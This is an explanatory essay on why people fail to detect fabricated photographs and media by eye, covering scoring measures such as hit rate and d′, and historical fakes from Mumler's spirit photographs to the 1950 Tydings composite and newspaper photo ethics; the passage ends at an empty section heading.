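# Why people fail to spot fabricated media by eye, and what has done the job instead

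## The idea that viewers can spot a fake, and the alternatives to it

Fabricated media are pictures, videos and recordings that someone has made or altered so that they misrepresent what happened. They can be made by any technique, from posing a photograph to having software generate a video from one sentence of instructions. The practice is about as old as photography, which dates from 1839, and people have repeatedly expected viewers to spot fakes by looking. Perceptual detection means judging whether an item is fake only by looking at it or listening to it. Other methods use something besides the viewer's impression, such as a publisher's rules, a laboratory measurement or a record of where the item came from.

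In 2013, critics disputed the authenticity of Paul Hansen's picture of men carrying two dead boys to their funeral in Gaza City, which had won the top award from World Press Photo, the Dutch foundation behind a leading photojournalism contest. *Der Spiegel* remarked that it seemed "almost too perfect to be true", and others called it a composite. Eduard de Kam, a digital photography expert who examined the picture for the foundation, compared Hansen's entry with the RAW file, the unprocessed data that a camera records. According to WUKY's *Experts Say Prize-Winning Photo Of Gaza Funeral Is Authentic* (2013), de Kam found every pixel "exactly in the same place" in both. Hansen had adjusted the tones and moved nothing. Under the 2026 rules in World Press Photo's *Verification process*, photographers whose entries reach the later rounds must supply the file as the camera recorded it, and two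 independent analysts compare it with the entry. Anyone who cannot supply the file is eliminated.

The expectation that viewers should spot fakes by themselves predates deepfakes. Bear's *Disillusioned*, a study of Victorian photography, describes magic shows, scientific demonstrations and philosophical games that invited audiences to test the reliability of their own eyes, until telling the real from the constructed became part of a person's social standing. In a modern version of this expectation, *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) treats human judgement as a "first line of defence" against deepfakes when detection software is unavailable or a decision cannot wait, though it also calls for technical standards and regulation. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) notes that this way of thinking often shifts responsibility for the harm a deepfake does onto users "framed as insufficiently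 skeptical".

### How people fabricate media

In a staged photograph, the camera accurately records a scene that someone has arranged to deceive. Smithsonian magazine's *What the History of 'Spirit Photography' Portends for the Future* lists Hippolyte Bayard's picture of himself posing as a drowned corpse as the first known fake photograph. Bayard, a Frenchman, claimed to have invented photography but lost the credit to Louis Daguerre.

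Retouching means changing a negative or a print by hand. Early photographers added the missing colour with powdered pigment, watercolour and oil paint, according to The Met's *Faking It*, the overview of a 2012 exhibition on manipulated photography before computers. Retouchers soon used the same skills for flattery and politics. DJangi (2024) recounts in *These manipulated photos are the original political deepfakes* that Soviet retouchers airbrushed out Stalin's physical imperfections and removed the secret police chief Nikolai Yezhov from a 1937 picture after he fell from power.

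A composite photograph combines parts of several pictures and is presented as a single exposure. Some photographers made composites by printing several negatives onto one sheet of paper. In 1857 George Washington Wilson instead cut figures out of individual portraits, arranged them as a society gathering and photographed the collage. His gallerist received "numerous inquiries" about when and where all these people had met.

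This work began moving onto computers in the early 1980s, when newspapers, magazines and advertising firms took up the first digital editing systems. Adobe released Photoshop 1.0 in 1990, and consumer digital cameras brought digital editing to millions of people from the late 1990s.

Generating media with AI requires no scene. Software trained on a large collection of images, video or sound produces a new item, often from a written description, or replaces part of an existing one. "Deepfake" originally meant a video in which AI had swapped one person's face for another's, but the engineer Matthew Stamm told DJangi that people now use it for many other kinds of AI-made fake. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from December 2025. After a minor earthquake in England, an account posted an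 AI-generated picture appearing to show bad damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the track, stopped trains until it could inspect the bridge, and 32 services ran late.

The last two techniques now overlap because ordinary editing programs contain generative tools. World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation* allows limited use of AI noise reduction but bans AI enlarging tools because they add information the camera never captured.

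A request for the original turns up different things depending on the technique. Retouched, composited and digitally edited pictures start from real exposures, so an original exists and differs from the published version. Someone who generated the whole image has no camera file to send. Contest entrants who submit a JPEG or phone picture instead of a RAW file must therefore also send the three frames before it and the three after. The original of a staged picture matches the published version, so World Press Photo's researchers separately check the story around the picture, including whether the event took place and whether the caption correctly identifies the people in the frame.

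Fabricated media and AI-generated media are different categories. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "synthetic content" for anything that algorithms have significantly altered or generated. A cartoon that its maker labels as AI work is synthetic but deceives nobody. Hippolyte Bayard's staged photograph of himself as a drowned man was fabricated but not synthetic. A genuine photograph with a false caption is neither fabricated nor synthetic, though it can mislead just as well.

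### How to score a viewer

Suppose a viewer sees ten images, five real photographs and five fakes, and must call each one real or fake. She catches four of the fakes and wrongly flags one photograph. Her hit rate, the share of fakes that she correctly calls fake, is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Her false alarm rate, the share of genuine items that she wrongly calls fake, is 1 out of 5, or 20%. Her accuracy, the share of all her answers that are right, is 8 out of 10, or 80%, because she judged four fakes and four photographs correctly.

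Another viewer does not bother to look and answers "real" ten times. He is right about the five photographs and scores 50%. So does a person who answers "fake" ten times and so, on average, does a person who tosses a coin. This is chance performance, the score within reach of someone who cannot tell the two kinds apart. On a balanced test, with as many fakes as real items, the arithmetic is simple. If H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then

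accuracy = ½ + ½(H − F).

Viewers score above 50% only if they call fakes fake more often than they call real media fake. A viewer who becomes more suspicious of everything, and so raises both rates by the same amount, does not improve their score.

Accuracy alone also hides what kind of mistakes a person makes. Researchers therefore often borrow two further measures from signal detection theory, a body of methods for studying how observers pick signals out of noise. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well an observer separates fakes from real items. The criterion, c, measures which answer the observer leans towards: zero is even-handed, a negative value means a lean towards "fake" and a positive one a lean towards "real". The formulas are d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a rate into a distance from the centre of a bell curve. Since z is infinite at 0% and 100%,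 researchers commonly add a half to each count and one to each total, so that 4 out of 5 becomes 4.5 out of 6. The ten-image test then gives these results:

| Viewer | Fakes caught | Photographs flagged | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 1.35 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 70% | 1.17 | −0.80 |
| Trusting | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 70% | 1.17 | +0.80 |
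| Always "real" | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 50% | 0 | +1.38 |
| Always "fake" | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 50% | 0 | −1.38 |

The suspicious and the trusting viewer see equally well and score the same, but the suspicious viewer rejects most of the real photographs and the trusting viewer accepts most of the fakes. If only hits (fakes correctly identified) counted, the suspicious viewer would tie for best of the five with the one who calls everything fake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns of the same problem in tests of how well people check AI-assisted work: "A test that scores only hits rewards suspicion." Public suspicion can also help a politician embarrassed by a genuine recording, who can call it a deepfake and hope to be believed. The advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake is called the liar's dividend.

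Real test results show the same patterns. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, tested 19 AI models on real and AI-made portraits and weighted the scores as if half the portraits were real. One model, llama-4-maverick, accepted 98.5% of the real photographs but caught only about 18% of the fakes, for a score of 58.3%. Another, claude-opus-4.8, caught 96.2% of the fakes but also labelled more than two thirds of the real photographs as AI-made, and scored 64.0%. A third, claude-fable-5, caught every fake but flagged 22.7% of the real photographs, and scored 88.6%. Adults in their twenties averaged almost the same score, 88.5%, without leaning toward either answer.

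Such scores are noisy when the test is short. A person who guesses on every image will get seven or more out of ten right about one time in six. Scores also depend heavily on the material. *Is this real?*, reviewing earlier experiments, reports accuracy from chance to 65% for still faces and from 58% to 89% for videos. A balanced test also sets the base rate, the share of items that are fake, at one half, but in daily life that share varies. With the same hit and false alarm rates, a person's calls of "fake" can be mostly right or mostly wrong depending on how common fakes are.

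### What can stand in for the viewer's eye

An institution can be held responsible for what it publishes. A newspaper, news agency, scientific journal or court sets rules for the people who supply it with pictures, asks them for evidence, and loses standing when a fake gets through. This shifts the burden of proof from the viewer to the supplier. In March 2024 the Associated Press and other agencies withdrew a family photograph that Kensington Palace had issued of the Princess of Wales and her children, after closer inspection showed manipulation, including a misalignment at Princess Charlotte's left hand. Britain's PA agency asked the palace for an explanation, received none and, as PBS reported, dropped the picture "in the absence of that clarification", without having to establish what the editing had changed. Courts have a formal version of this demand called authentication, the showing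 a party must make before the court may treat an item as what that party says it is.

Requiring raw files can catch problems that expert judges let through. World Press Photo required finalists in its 2015 contest to send in theirs, and TIME reported that the organisers disqualified up to 20% of the entries that had reached the penultimate round, for manipulation or careless processing.

Forensic analysis measures physical or statistical traces in a file or print to determine whether someone altered or generated it. For an old print, conservators can examine the chemical composition, the age of the paper and any applied colouring, Micah Messenheimer, photography curator at the Library of Congress, told DJangi. For a digital file, the evidence is in the pixels, and an automatic detector is software trained on many examples to classify media as genuine or AI-generated. Forensic analysis can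 also be wrong. An analysis by Neal Krawetz was the basis for the claim that Hansen's picture was "almost certainly a composite of three different photos". Hany Farid and Kevin Connor, the specialists who examined the picture for World Press Photo, called that analysis "deeply flawed".

Provenance is the record of where an item came from and what people have done to it since. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) describes the change of approach as asking "where did this come from?" instead of "does it look fake?". Examples of provenance include a RAW file, a contact sheet from a roll of film, and a library's knowledge of who owned a print. Two newer forms apply to digital files. Content Credentials are signed provenance records that software attaches to a media file under C2PA, a technical standard named after the industry coalition that wrote it. A watermark is a signal that a generator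 hides in its output so that software can later recognise the origin.

Provenance depends on people keeping and reading the records properly. In November 2026 *The New York Times* told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on assignments for the paper. According to anoni.net's *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), it did so because features of the program use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and can leave data in the file that identifies a news photograph as AI-generated. NIST adds that even an authentic picture misleads if someone takes it out of context, and it considers none of the technical methods a complete solution by itself.

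### Three questions for every case

It is hard to tell from a headline that a fake "was exposed" how much people contributed by looking at it. Three questions help, whether the item is an 1860s print or a recent video: who first doubted it, what evidence settled whether it was fake, and what made the next fake harder to pass off as real.

In January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer in Minnesota, that showed her in tears. Among the people who disputed it that day was her attorney, Jordan Kushner, who had been at the arrest and said she was calm. The matter was settled by the original, which the homeland security secretary had posted 33 minutes earlier and which showed her with a neutral expression. An Associated Press fact check in The Journal, *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney* (2026),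 noted that a badge and the lights behind a curtain were in identical positions in both pictures. According to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*, the alteration was apparent only in that comparison. A White House official responded to the criticism by saying that "the memes will continue."

Sometimes a viewer does notice the first sign of a fake. In 2007 Kathryn Blackwell, a reading room assistant at the Library of Congress, was refiling a picture of General Ulysses S. Grant on horseback when she thought, "Something's off here." It took research into the source photographs to show that the picture was a composite from around 1902.

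The case for leaving detection to individual viewers would be strong if, in most cases, ordinary viewers with only the item in front of them raised the first doubt early enough to matter, and what they saw was enough to settle it. Later fakes would also have to be less successful because viewers in general had learned what to look for, without rejecting more genuine pictures. If the first doubts came instead from eyewitnesses, archivists or editors with access to the original, and if originals and confessions settled the matter, then viewers have a smaller but still useful role in noticing a reason to ask.

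Case histories can't fully answer these questions, because they include only the fakes that somebody eventually exposed and give little information about how many genuine pictures viewers wrongly rejected in the same years. Measuring hit rates and false alarm rates requires experiments, in which the researcher knows which items are fake.

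## Faked photographs and how they were exposed, from the 1860s to the 1980s

### William Mumler's spirit photographs

In 1861 William Mumler, a jewellery engraver in Boston, developed a photograph of himself and found a second, fainter figure on the plate, probably because he had reused the glass without cleaning it properly. The figure was likely Hannah Green, a medium whom he later married (Strochlic, 2025, *Why the U.S. was so obsessed with 'ghost photos'*). Mumler told friends, possibly as a joke, that it looked like a dead cousin. Spiritualists, who believed that the dead could communicate with the living, took the picture seriously, and their newspapers spread the story. Mumler opened a studio and, according to HistoryNet, charged $10 for a dozen prints, five times the going rate, with no guarantee that a spirit would appear.

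Nobody proved how Mumler made the later ghosts. Scott, an art historian, notes that photographers at his 1869 court hearing named nine possible methods. Mark Osterman, a historian of photographic processes at the George Eastman Museum, thinks Mumler added the ghosts during printing. As Connecticut College describes his theory, Mumler let witnesses inspect the portrait negative, then slipped a second negative with a ghost on it underneath before exposing the paper. That would explain why people who followed the plate from cleaning to development found nothing. But in two stories the ghost appeared on the negative itself. One, from Mumler's autobiography, is about James Black, a Boston photographer who had bet $50 that he could catch him cheating. The other is about Charles Livermore, a financier whom the New York *Sun* sent to look for the trick and who recognised the ghost as his dead wife.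 If these stories are accurate, Mumler at least sometimes did something before the printing stage. Oscar Mason, a photographer, showed one way to do this. According to Hull's *New York Correspondence*, an 1869 letter to the *Philadelphia Photographer*, Mason copied a figure onto a small piece of transparent mica, mounted it on a stick, slipped it into the camera while focusing and took it out again with the plate holder.

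The ghosts in spirit photographs did not have to be good likenesses. P. T. Barnum, the showman, described an unnamed spirit photographer's routine in a book chapter that Standard Ebooks reproduces. The man asked customers how the dead person had looked and worn their hair, then picked the nearest match from a stock of old negatives. Most people in the mid-19th century had never sat for a photograph, Scott points out, so customers had only their memories to compare. The photographer risked exposure if the people on the old negatives were still alive and living nearby. Waldorf (2024), in *The Man Who Photographed Ghosts*, writes that in February 1863 a doctor recognised the "spirit" in his own portrait as a living man. Strochlic writes instead that a former client saw his living wife posing as a ghost in someone else's portrait. Both may have happened. Mumler's Boston trade declined, and in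 1868 he moved to New York.

Photographers led the opposition to Mumler there. Members of a photographic society complained about him, and a science editor at the *World* newspaper took the complaint to the mayor. A city marshal, Joseph Tooker, posed as a customer and paid for a portrait with a dead relative, but the portrait did not show one. Police arrested Mumler in April 1869. Justice Joseph Dowling then held a preliminary hearing to decide whether the case should go to a grand jury. The defence called photographers who had watched Mumler at work without finding a trick, and clients who had recognised their dead.

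The prosecution answered the photographers with a demonstration. Abraham Bogardus, another photographer, had made a picture of Barnum with the ghost of Abraham Lincoln. Barnum knew beforehand that Bogardus would trick him and watched every step, from the cleaning of the glass to the development, but could not see how it was done. Mason fooled half a dozen people the same way, including one who understood photography. All of them swore that they had been fooled, and none had any reason to want the ghosts to be real. Hull, who was openly hostile to Mumler, asked how a credulous customer with no knowledge of photography could be expected to do better.

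Luthera Reeves identified the figure in her spirit photograph as her dead son because it had the same curvature of the spine. According to the American Philosophical Society, the prosecution argued that the forms were so vague that customers saw what they wished to see. Barnum's chapter includes a more extreme, second-hand story about a woman who bought a spirit photograph of a brother she believed had been killed in battle. She went home, found him alive, and concluded that an evil spirit had impersonated him. Looking more closely at the photograph would not have helped her. In 1875 the French spirit photographer Edouard Buguet confessed in court, demonstrated his technique and went to prison for a year, but his followers still refused to believe that he was a fraud.

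Trained observers did find faults in Mumler's prints. Hull noticed that in one of them the ghost's face was lit from the opposite side to the sitter's. The ghost was supposedly reaching round the man from behind to hold a bouquet in front of him, but her upper arm hung straight down, as it would in an ordinary portrait. Another photographer told the court that Livermore's picture was "a transparent lie on its face" because the shadows ran in two directions. Both had correctly detected a fake by eye, but Mumler's side replied that spirits supply their own light. Hull thought this was nonsense, since a lamp flame has no shaded side, but believers could still accept it.

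The prosecution also had evidence from outside the pictures. According to the American Museum of Photography's *The Mumler Mystery*, the prosecution showed that the same "ghost" appeared in photographs from Boston and New York and was a living person. Dowling said he was "morally convinced" of fraud, but he let Mumler go because the prosecution had not proved how Mumler did it. Hull blamed Dowling for the lack of proof, because the justice had refused to order the seizure of Mumler's equipment when the complaint came in.

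The hearing did not make fakes much harder to sell. Mumler spent $3,000 on legal fees and lost much of his reputation, but he went back to Boston and carried on. Mary Todd Lincoln, the president's widow, sat for him in the early 1870s, knowing about the prosecution, and got a picture with her husband's ghost. The case also damaged trust in genuine photographs. On 4 May 1869 the *World*, whose own editor had started the case, asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" It imagined a composite of the preacher Henry Ward Beecher in a woman's embrace and worried about private reputations and future historians. *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) quotes the column for its striking similarity to recent predictions about deepfakes.

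### Eugène Appert's scenes of the Paris Commune

Whereas Mumler's customers chose to visit him, Eugène Appert, a Parisian portrait photographer, sold pictures of public events to anyone. In the spring of 1871 left-wing insurgents held Paris as the Commune until government troops crushed them. Appert paid for a licence to photograph the prisoners. Clifford (2025) reports in *Eugène Appert, who photoshopped the Paris Commune* that he offered them unlimited free prints, and that many had relatives bring clean clothes so that they would look respectable. He then photographed actors in costume and the streets where killings had taken place, pasted the actors onto the street scenes and put the prisoners' heads on the actors' bodies.

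The series, *Crimes of the Commune*, had nine scenes. Appert worked fast. Communards shot the newspaper editor Gustave Chaudey on 23 May, and the German museum database museum-digital dates the montage of his death to early June. The title of another scene, the killing of the Dominicans of Arcueil, includes a street address, a date and a time, half past four.

It is unclear how many buyers thought they were looking at a real execution. The prints sold in their thousands and other sellers pirated them, but sales are weak evidence of belief, since people also buy pictures they know to be reconstructions. The government later banned the prints for "disturbing the public peace", which the Metropolitan Museum of Art takes as a sign that they were effective propaganda. Clifford describes the ban, in December 1871, as covering images of the Commune generally, when most of the trials were over and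 the government wanted to move on. On either account the government objected to the subject and its effect on public feeling, so the ban is not evidence that anybody had exposed the pictures as montages. Habgood-Coote thinks it likely that a public unfamiliar with photographic tricks took the prints seriously. He also mentions a historian who, in the 1930s, mistook the montages for real photographs of staged events.

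It is also unclear who first recognized the scenes as fakes. A viewer could have grown suspicious without studying the print, by asking how a photographer came to be standing beside a firing squad. The prison portraits are better evidence, and many survive for comparison. The activist Louise Michel has her arms crossed both in her portrait and in Appert's montage of the women's prison at Versailles.

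The ban ended his trade in Commune scenes, but he kept making montages. He later altered a portrait of Marguerite Diblanc, a Belgian cook convicted of murder in London in 1872. Many archives hold the print, and Clifford found it labelled as a picture of a *pétroleuse*, one of the women rumoured to have set Paris on fire. She noticed that the head and body are turned a few degrees apart. A careful viewer can find this kind of fault, but the label stayed on the picture.

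### The Cottingley fairies

In July 1917 Elsie Wright, a teenager in the Yorkshire village of Cottingley, photographed her younger cousin Frances Griffiths in the garden with paper cutouts of dancing fairies. The cutouts were Elsie's drawings, fixed to the ground with hat pins. The photograph was the first of five such pictures.

Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, was a spiritualist who had lost a son, and he wanted the pictures to be real. According to Digital Camera World's *What this 109-year-old deepfake can teach us about spotting AI photos today*, he still had them checked by Kodak and by Harold Snelling, an independent expert in photographic manipulation. Both reported that there had been no double exposure.

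They were right. Nobody had combined two exposures, and the camera had accurately recorded paper figures in a garden. Kodak and Snelling were looking for darkroom tricks, and Conan Doyle treated their answer as if it also covered what had been in front of the lens. The experts made the opposite mistake to the French historian, who assumed that Appert's scenes were staged and overlooked the darkroom work. In both cases trained people recognised only the technique they had in mind.

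Snelling, one of the experts who vouched for the photographs, also improved their exposure and added detail to the fairies' wings before they went into print. Conan Doyle never knew that the picture he championed in *The Strand Magazine* in 1920 was not quite the one Elsie had taken.

The original was little help here, unlike in most cases of retouching. Comparing Elsie's picture with the published one would have revealed Snelling's work on the wings, but the fairies were in both. A confession to a journalist settled the matter in 1983, 66 years after the first picture. The cousins had kept quiet because they did not want to humiliate Conan Doyle and his associates while they were alive. By then Conan Doyle had been dead for more than fifty years, and although the confession corrected the record, it came too late to protect anyone who had been fooled. Digital Camera World says that the image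 "fooled millions", but nobody counted, and readers of *The Strand* could have enjoyed the story without believing it.

### Yezhov and the Soviet retouchers

A 1937 photograph showed Stalin with three colleagues, including the secret police chief Nikolai Yezhov. Soviet retouchers removed Yezhov, and the photograph was printed again without him in 1940, after his execution. The historian Jessica Werneke told DJangi that the art departments of official publications, journals and newspapers did most of this kind of retouching, so the institutions that might have checked the picture were the ones that altered it.

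If the retoucher did the job well, readers who had only the 1940 version of the photograph could not have told by looking that a fourth man, Yezhov, had once stood there. Readers who had kept the 1937 version needed no skill to see the change. The earlier printing settles that the photograph was altered, but it is very unclear who first noticed. Many people may have. Yezhov had run the secret police, and a Soviet citizen who remembered his face had good reasons not to mention it. Someone who saw the trick, had no wish to believe it, and kept quiet would have left no more trace in the history than someone who was completely fooled.

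While the Soviet state controlled the press, nothing made it harder to retouch the next photograph. Decades later, an official portrait of Mikhail Gorbachev left out the birthmark on his head, an omission that anyone who had seen him could have pointed out.

### Senator Tydings and Earl Browder

The best-documented of the five fakes had a caption that revealed it was fake. In 1950 Millard Tydings, a Democratic senator from Maryland, chaired the inquiry into Senator Joseph McCarthy's charges that there were Communists in the State Department. His committee's majority report called the charges "a fraud and a hoax". Tydings ran for re-election that November against John Marshall Butler, whose side distributed 303,206 copies of a four-page tabloid, *From the Record*, in the last days of the campaign. A photograph on the back page appeared to show Tydings listening closely to Earl Browder, the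 Communist leader.

The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Maryland Senatorial Election of 1950* (1951) uses sworn testimony to describe how the picture was made. Garvin Tankersley, assistant managing editor of the *Washington Times-Herald*, which printed the tabloid, searched the paper's files and found genuine photographs of the two men together at the hearings, but the men were not close enough to each other. So he chose a 1950 photograph of Browder testifying and a 1938 photograph of Tydings listening to election returns. The art department reversed Browder's image, trimmed it to fit beside Tydings and photographed the result. The newspaper's lawyers read the page proofs and saw no libel.

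The caption described Browder as "shown at left in this composite picture" and quoted Tydings saying "Oh, thank you, sir" to him. Tankersley told the senators that he saw nothing wrong with the picture, because it would attract attention and readers could then "read the caption". The committee thought the picture gave an immediate impression of being a real photograph. That seems a fair reading of a layout designed to catch the eye first, but it was the senators' impression and not a finding about voters. Nobody found out how many readers got as far as the word "composite", or knew what it meant.

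Tydings was the first to object, in the press and on the radio on the eve of the election. He knew from memory that the scene was false, so he did not need to examine the picture. His objection reached some people, including Edward Freeman, chairman of the small group named on the masthead, who learned that the tabloid existed from a newspaper report of the complaint. Butler won by 43,111 votes.

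The hearings began in February 1951, and 49 witnesses testified in public. The exhibits included the two source photographs, and Tankersley explained how he had used them. McCarthy, whose staff had supplied pictures and text for the tabloid, did not accept the committee's invitations to appear. By then no one disputed that the picture was a composite, and the senators were establishing who had made it and why.

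Opinions differed about how much the photograph had mattered, and neither the committee nor Time had a way to measure it. The committee found that the tabloid as a whole had some effect but was not the dominant influence, and also pointed to anger over a sales tax and a national swing to the Republicans. Time's *Weighed in the Balance* attributed the defeat to McCarthy's attacks, which included the photograph.

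This case led to attempts to prevent similar ones. The committee recommended a federal ban on composites that misrepresent candidates, and it wanted the drafters to consider voice recordings and motion pictures as well as photographs. Maryland had already changed its election law because of the hearings. Butler kept his seat because the Senate had no rule against what his campaign had done, and the committee thought it unfair to write one retroactively.

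### What settled the cases

| Case | Year | Audience | First doubter | Deciding evidence | Time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumler | 1861–69 | Bereaved sitters, spiritualists | Boston photographers and sitters | "Ghosts" recognised as living people; the court found the proof of fraud insufficient | About two years in Boston |
| Appert | 1871 | Buyers of prints in France | Unclear | His prison portraits, which he reused in the scenes | Unclear; a historian misread them in the 1930s |
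| Cottingley | 1917, published 1920 | Magazine readers | Unclear; Conan Doyle asked for checks | Confession | 66 years |
| Yezhov | 1940 | Readers of Soviet publications | Unclear | The 1937 printing | Immediate for anyone who had both versions |
| Tydings | 1950 | Maryland voters | Tydings himself | Caption, source photographs, sworn testimony | Days for his denial, three to five months for the sworn account |

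People exposed these fakes mainly through recognised faces, originals, sworn testimony and confessions, and three of the cases fit this well. The original of the Yezhov picture exists, the makers of the fairy photographs confessed, and the Tydings composite can be compared with its two originals, which a man explained under oath how he had joined.

Mumler's case fits only partly. His business in Boston suffered when people recognised faces in his pictures, but that was not enough for Dowling in New York, who wanted evidence of how the photographs were made. Buguet's case shows that even a confession and a live demonstration convince only people who are willing to be persuaded. The evidence in Appert's case is good, but there is no recorded moment of exposure, or at least none that the historian of the 1930s knew of.

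Some people who worked with photographs did spot fakes by eye. The photographers who objected to the shadows in Mumler's prints were right, judging from the prints alone. The library assistant who doubted the picture of General Grant handled old pictures for a living, and was also right. Researchers traced the head to a June 1864 portrait at Cold Harbor, the horse and body to a picture of another officer, and the background to a third photograph.

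Responding to a fake quickly mattered as much as proving it was fake. Tydings's denial came within days, which was still nearly too late for the election, and indisputable evidence came months after the vote.

### The fakes and viewers missing from the record

The Grant picture went undetected for about a century, and there is no way to count the composites that have still not been found. If people mostly expose fakes through originals, confessions and recognised faces, then a fake whose negatives were destroyed and whose maker never confessed will tend to stay hidden, and so will be missing from the evidence as a counterexample. Mumler, for example, destroyed all his negatives shortly before his death.

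A less obvious bias runs in the other direction. Some fakes must have been so clumsy that the first people to see them recognized them and threw them away. Those fakes led to no hearings, and historians have little reason to write about them. The famous cases are therefore mostly fakes that got past their first viewers. This makes ordinary eyesight look worse than it was, though it is impossible to tell from these cases by how much.

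Evidence of what audiences believed is also poor. For Mumler, it comes largely from witnesses the defence picked, newspaper reporters who mocked them, and the autobiography of Mumler himself, who had been accused of fraud. The story of Black's amazement in the darkroom comes from that autobiography. Livermore told the court that he had gone "as a skeptic", but HistoryNet describes him as a spiritualist, so it is hard to say whether the trick fooled him or he saw what he hoped to see. For Appert, the evidence is sales and a ban, and for the Tydings tabloid it is a print run and an election result that had several other causes.

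Later retellings add errors. Strochlic writes that the judge who freed Mumler admitted to having often seen spirits in the courtroom. HistoryNet attributes that statement to John Edmonds, a retired judge who testified for the defence, which is much more plausible. Ghosts of DC's *How Joe McCarthy's Doctored Photo Ended Sen. Millard Tydings in 1950* (2026) describes the Browder half of the composite as showing him giving a speech in 1940. According to the Senate report, which drew on the photograph itself and the man who chose it, Browder was testifying in 1950.

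## How newspapers and news agencies came to police their own photographs

Garvin Tankersley, the newspaper editor behind the 1950 Tydings composite photograph, told the Senate that he saw nothing wrong with it. By then, other American newspapers had been promising for about half a century not to publish such fakes. The promise, which no law required, came out of a long argument within the trade that began over written stories and only later extended to photographs.

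### How "fake" became an insult

Until the mid-1880s "fake" was slang in the theatre and the criminal underworld. *I believe in faking* (Tucher, 2017) traces how American reporters then adopted it as a cheerful word for adding details they had not seen. A contributor to *The Writer*, a trade journal, called this "not exactly lying". An 1894 handbook for young journalists recommended "truth in essentials, imagination in non-essentials". That year George Grantham Bain, who later ran a picture syndicate, defended faking by citing the wedding of the secretary of state's daughter. Readers expected a full account, but the wedding took place less than an hour before the afternoon deadline, so nobody had time to write one from observation.

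Faking always had more critics than defenders, and by the late 1890s reporters who wanted to be seen as professionals had stopped boasting about it. Even Joseph Pulitzer's sensationalist *New York World* hung signs in its newsrooms reading "Accuracy, Accuracy, Accuracy!" People had also begun to talk of fake butter, fake wills and faked prizefights, and "fake" no longer sounded harmless.

Photographs played little part in this first round, because daily newspapers printed hardly any until about 1900. The illustrated papers had engravers copy photographs by hand, often trying to improve them. Stephen Horgan, an engraver whom Habgood-Coote quotes, wrote in 1884 that newspapers altered all photographs "to a greater or lesser degree". Many editors and readers preferred drawings. In the late 1890s the *New York Herald* no longer sent its artists out with the reporter, and expected them to imagine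 the scene from the story.

Just as reporters were dropping the word, portrait and art photographers adopted it. "I believe in faking," Morris Parkinson told the Photographers' Association of America in 1902, reportedly to an enthusiastic response. He meant improving a negative or a print by any means available. C. H. Claudy, a Washington photographer, described working on a winter scene with crayons and sponges until the snow looked "clammy". Portrait photographers used faking to flatter their customers, and art photographers wanted credit for a skill that hobbyists lacked.

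News photographers instead appealed to the public on the grounds that they had been there. Smaller cameras and faster shutters let them photograph events as they happened. An illustrator could draw a rhinoceros without leaving home, but a photographer had to go and find one. "The camera does not lie," a writer declared in the *American Annual of Photography* in 1900. In 1907, another writer supported the claim with a novelist's remark that a photograph is truth "done by machinery". Tucher found the passage the writer apparently had in mind, and it argues that photographs are much less expressive than paintings.

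News photographers showed their honesty by attacking other people's fakes. Trade journals exposed a newspaper that had illustrated a fire with a picture of the wrong city, one that had erased a crowd from around the King of England, and one that had paid a young woman ten dollars to pose as a suicide. The journals chose flagrant cases and ignored the touched-up skies that most photographers excused. By 1905 one journal was assuring its readers that the "better class of papers" never used fakes.

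This evidence shows how photographers wanted the public to see them. Readers' own views are harder to know. One writer said that the public demanded truth, but defenders of faking had also claimed to be giving the public what it wanted. According to PetaPixel's *113 Years Ago, the US Tried to Outlaw Fake Photographs* (2025), a scandal over doctored pictures of the president led a senator to introduce a bill in 1912 against making, showing or distributing fraudulent photographs. The bill failed, and editors continued to police photographs themselves.

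### The *Evening Graphic*'s composographs

The *New York Evening Graphic*, a tabloid that ran from 1924 to 1932, ignored the new etiquette. When photographers could not reach a scene, such as a closed courtroom, a bedroom or an execution, the staff posed models to re-enact it. Harry Grogin, the assistant art director, then pasted in the faces of the real people. American Heritage's *What do you do if there's no photographer around when Valentino meets* (1982) reports that he sometimes merged as many as twenty photographs. The paper called these pictures "composographs". Stepno's *The Evening Graphic's Tabloid Reality* reproduces the front page for 17 March 1927, which showed the film star Rudolph Valentino meeting the tenor Enrico Caruso in the afterlife, with a caption crediting a psychic's description.

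Writers disagree about whether the *Graphic* was trying to fool anyone. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), by Habgood-Coote, says that the newspaper presented the composites as genuine. Its photo editor maintained that they were meant to catch the eye, and the editors claimed that printing the word "composograph" kept them honest. Readers didn't need a trained eye to tell that a picture of Valentino in heaven was fabricated, but a courtroom scene was harder to recognise as fake, and the label would have told little to a reader who did not know the newspaper's invented word. The caption under the Tydings composite had the same weakness.

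The trade norm does not clearly explain why the *Graphic* stopped running composites. Stepno read the paper on microfilm, along with the trade magazine *Editor & Publisher* and other criticism from the 1920s, and found that the loudest complaints were about nudity and bedroom scenes on the front page. The paper sold up to 350,000 copies, but advertisers were wary of it. It gave up composites in a last attempt to look respectable, then went bankrupt. Commercial pressure therefore helped end the fakes, though it was mainly a reaction to the paper's sexual content.

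### Four digital scandals

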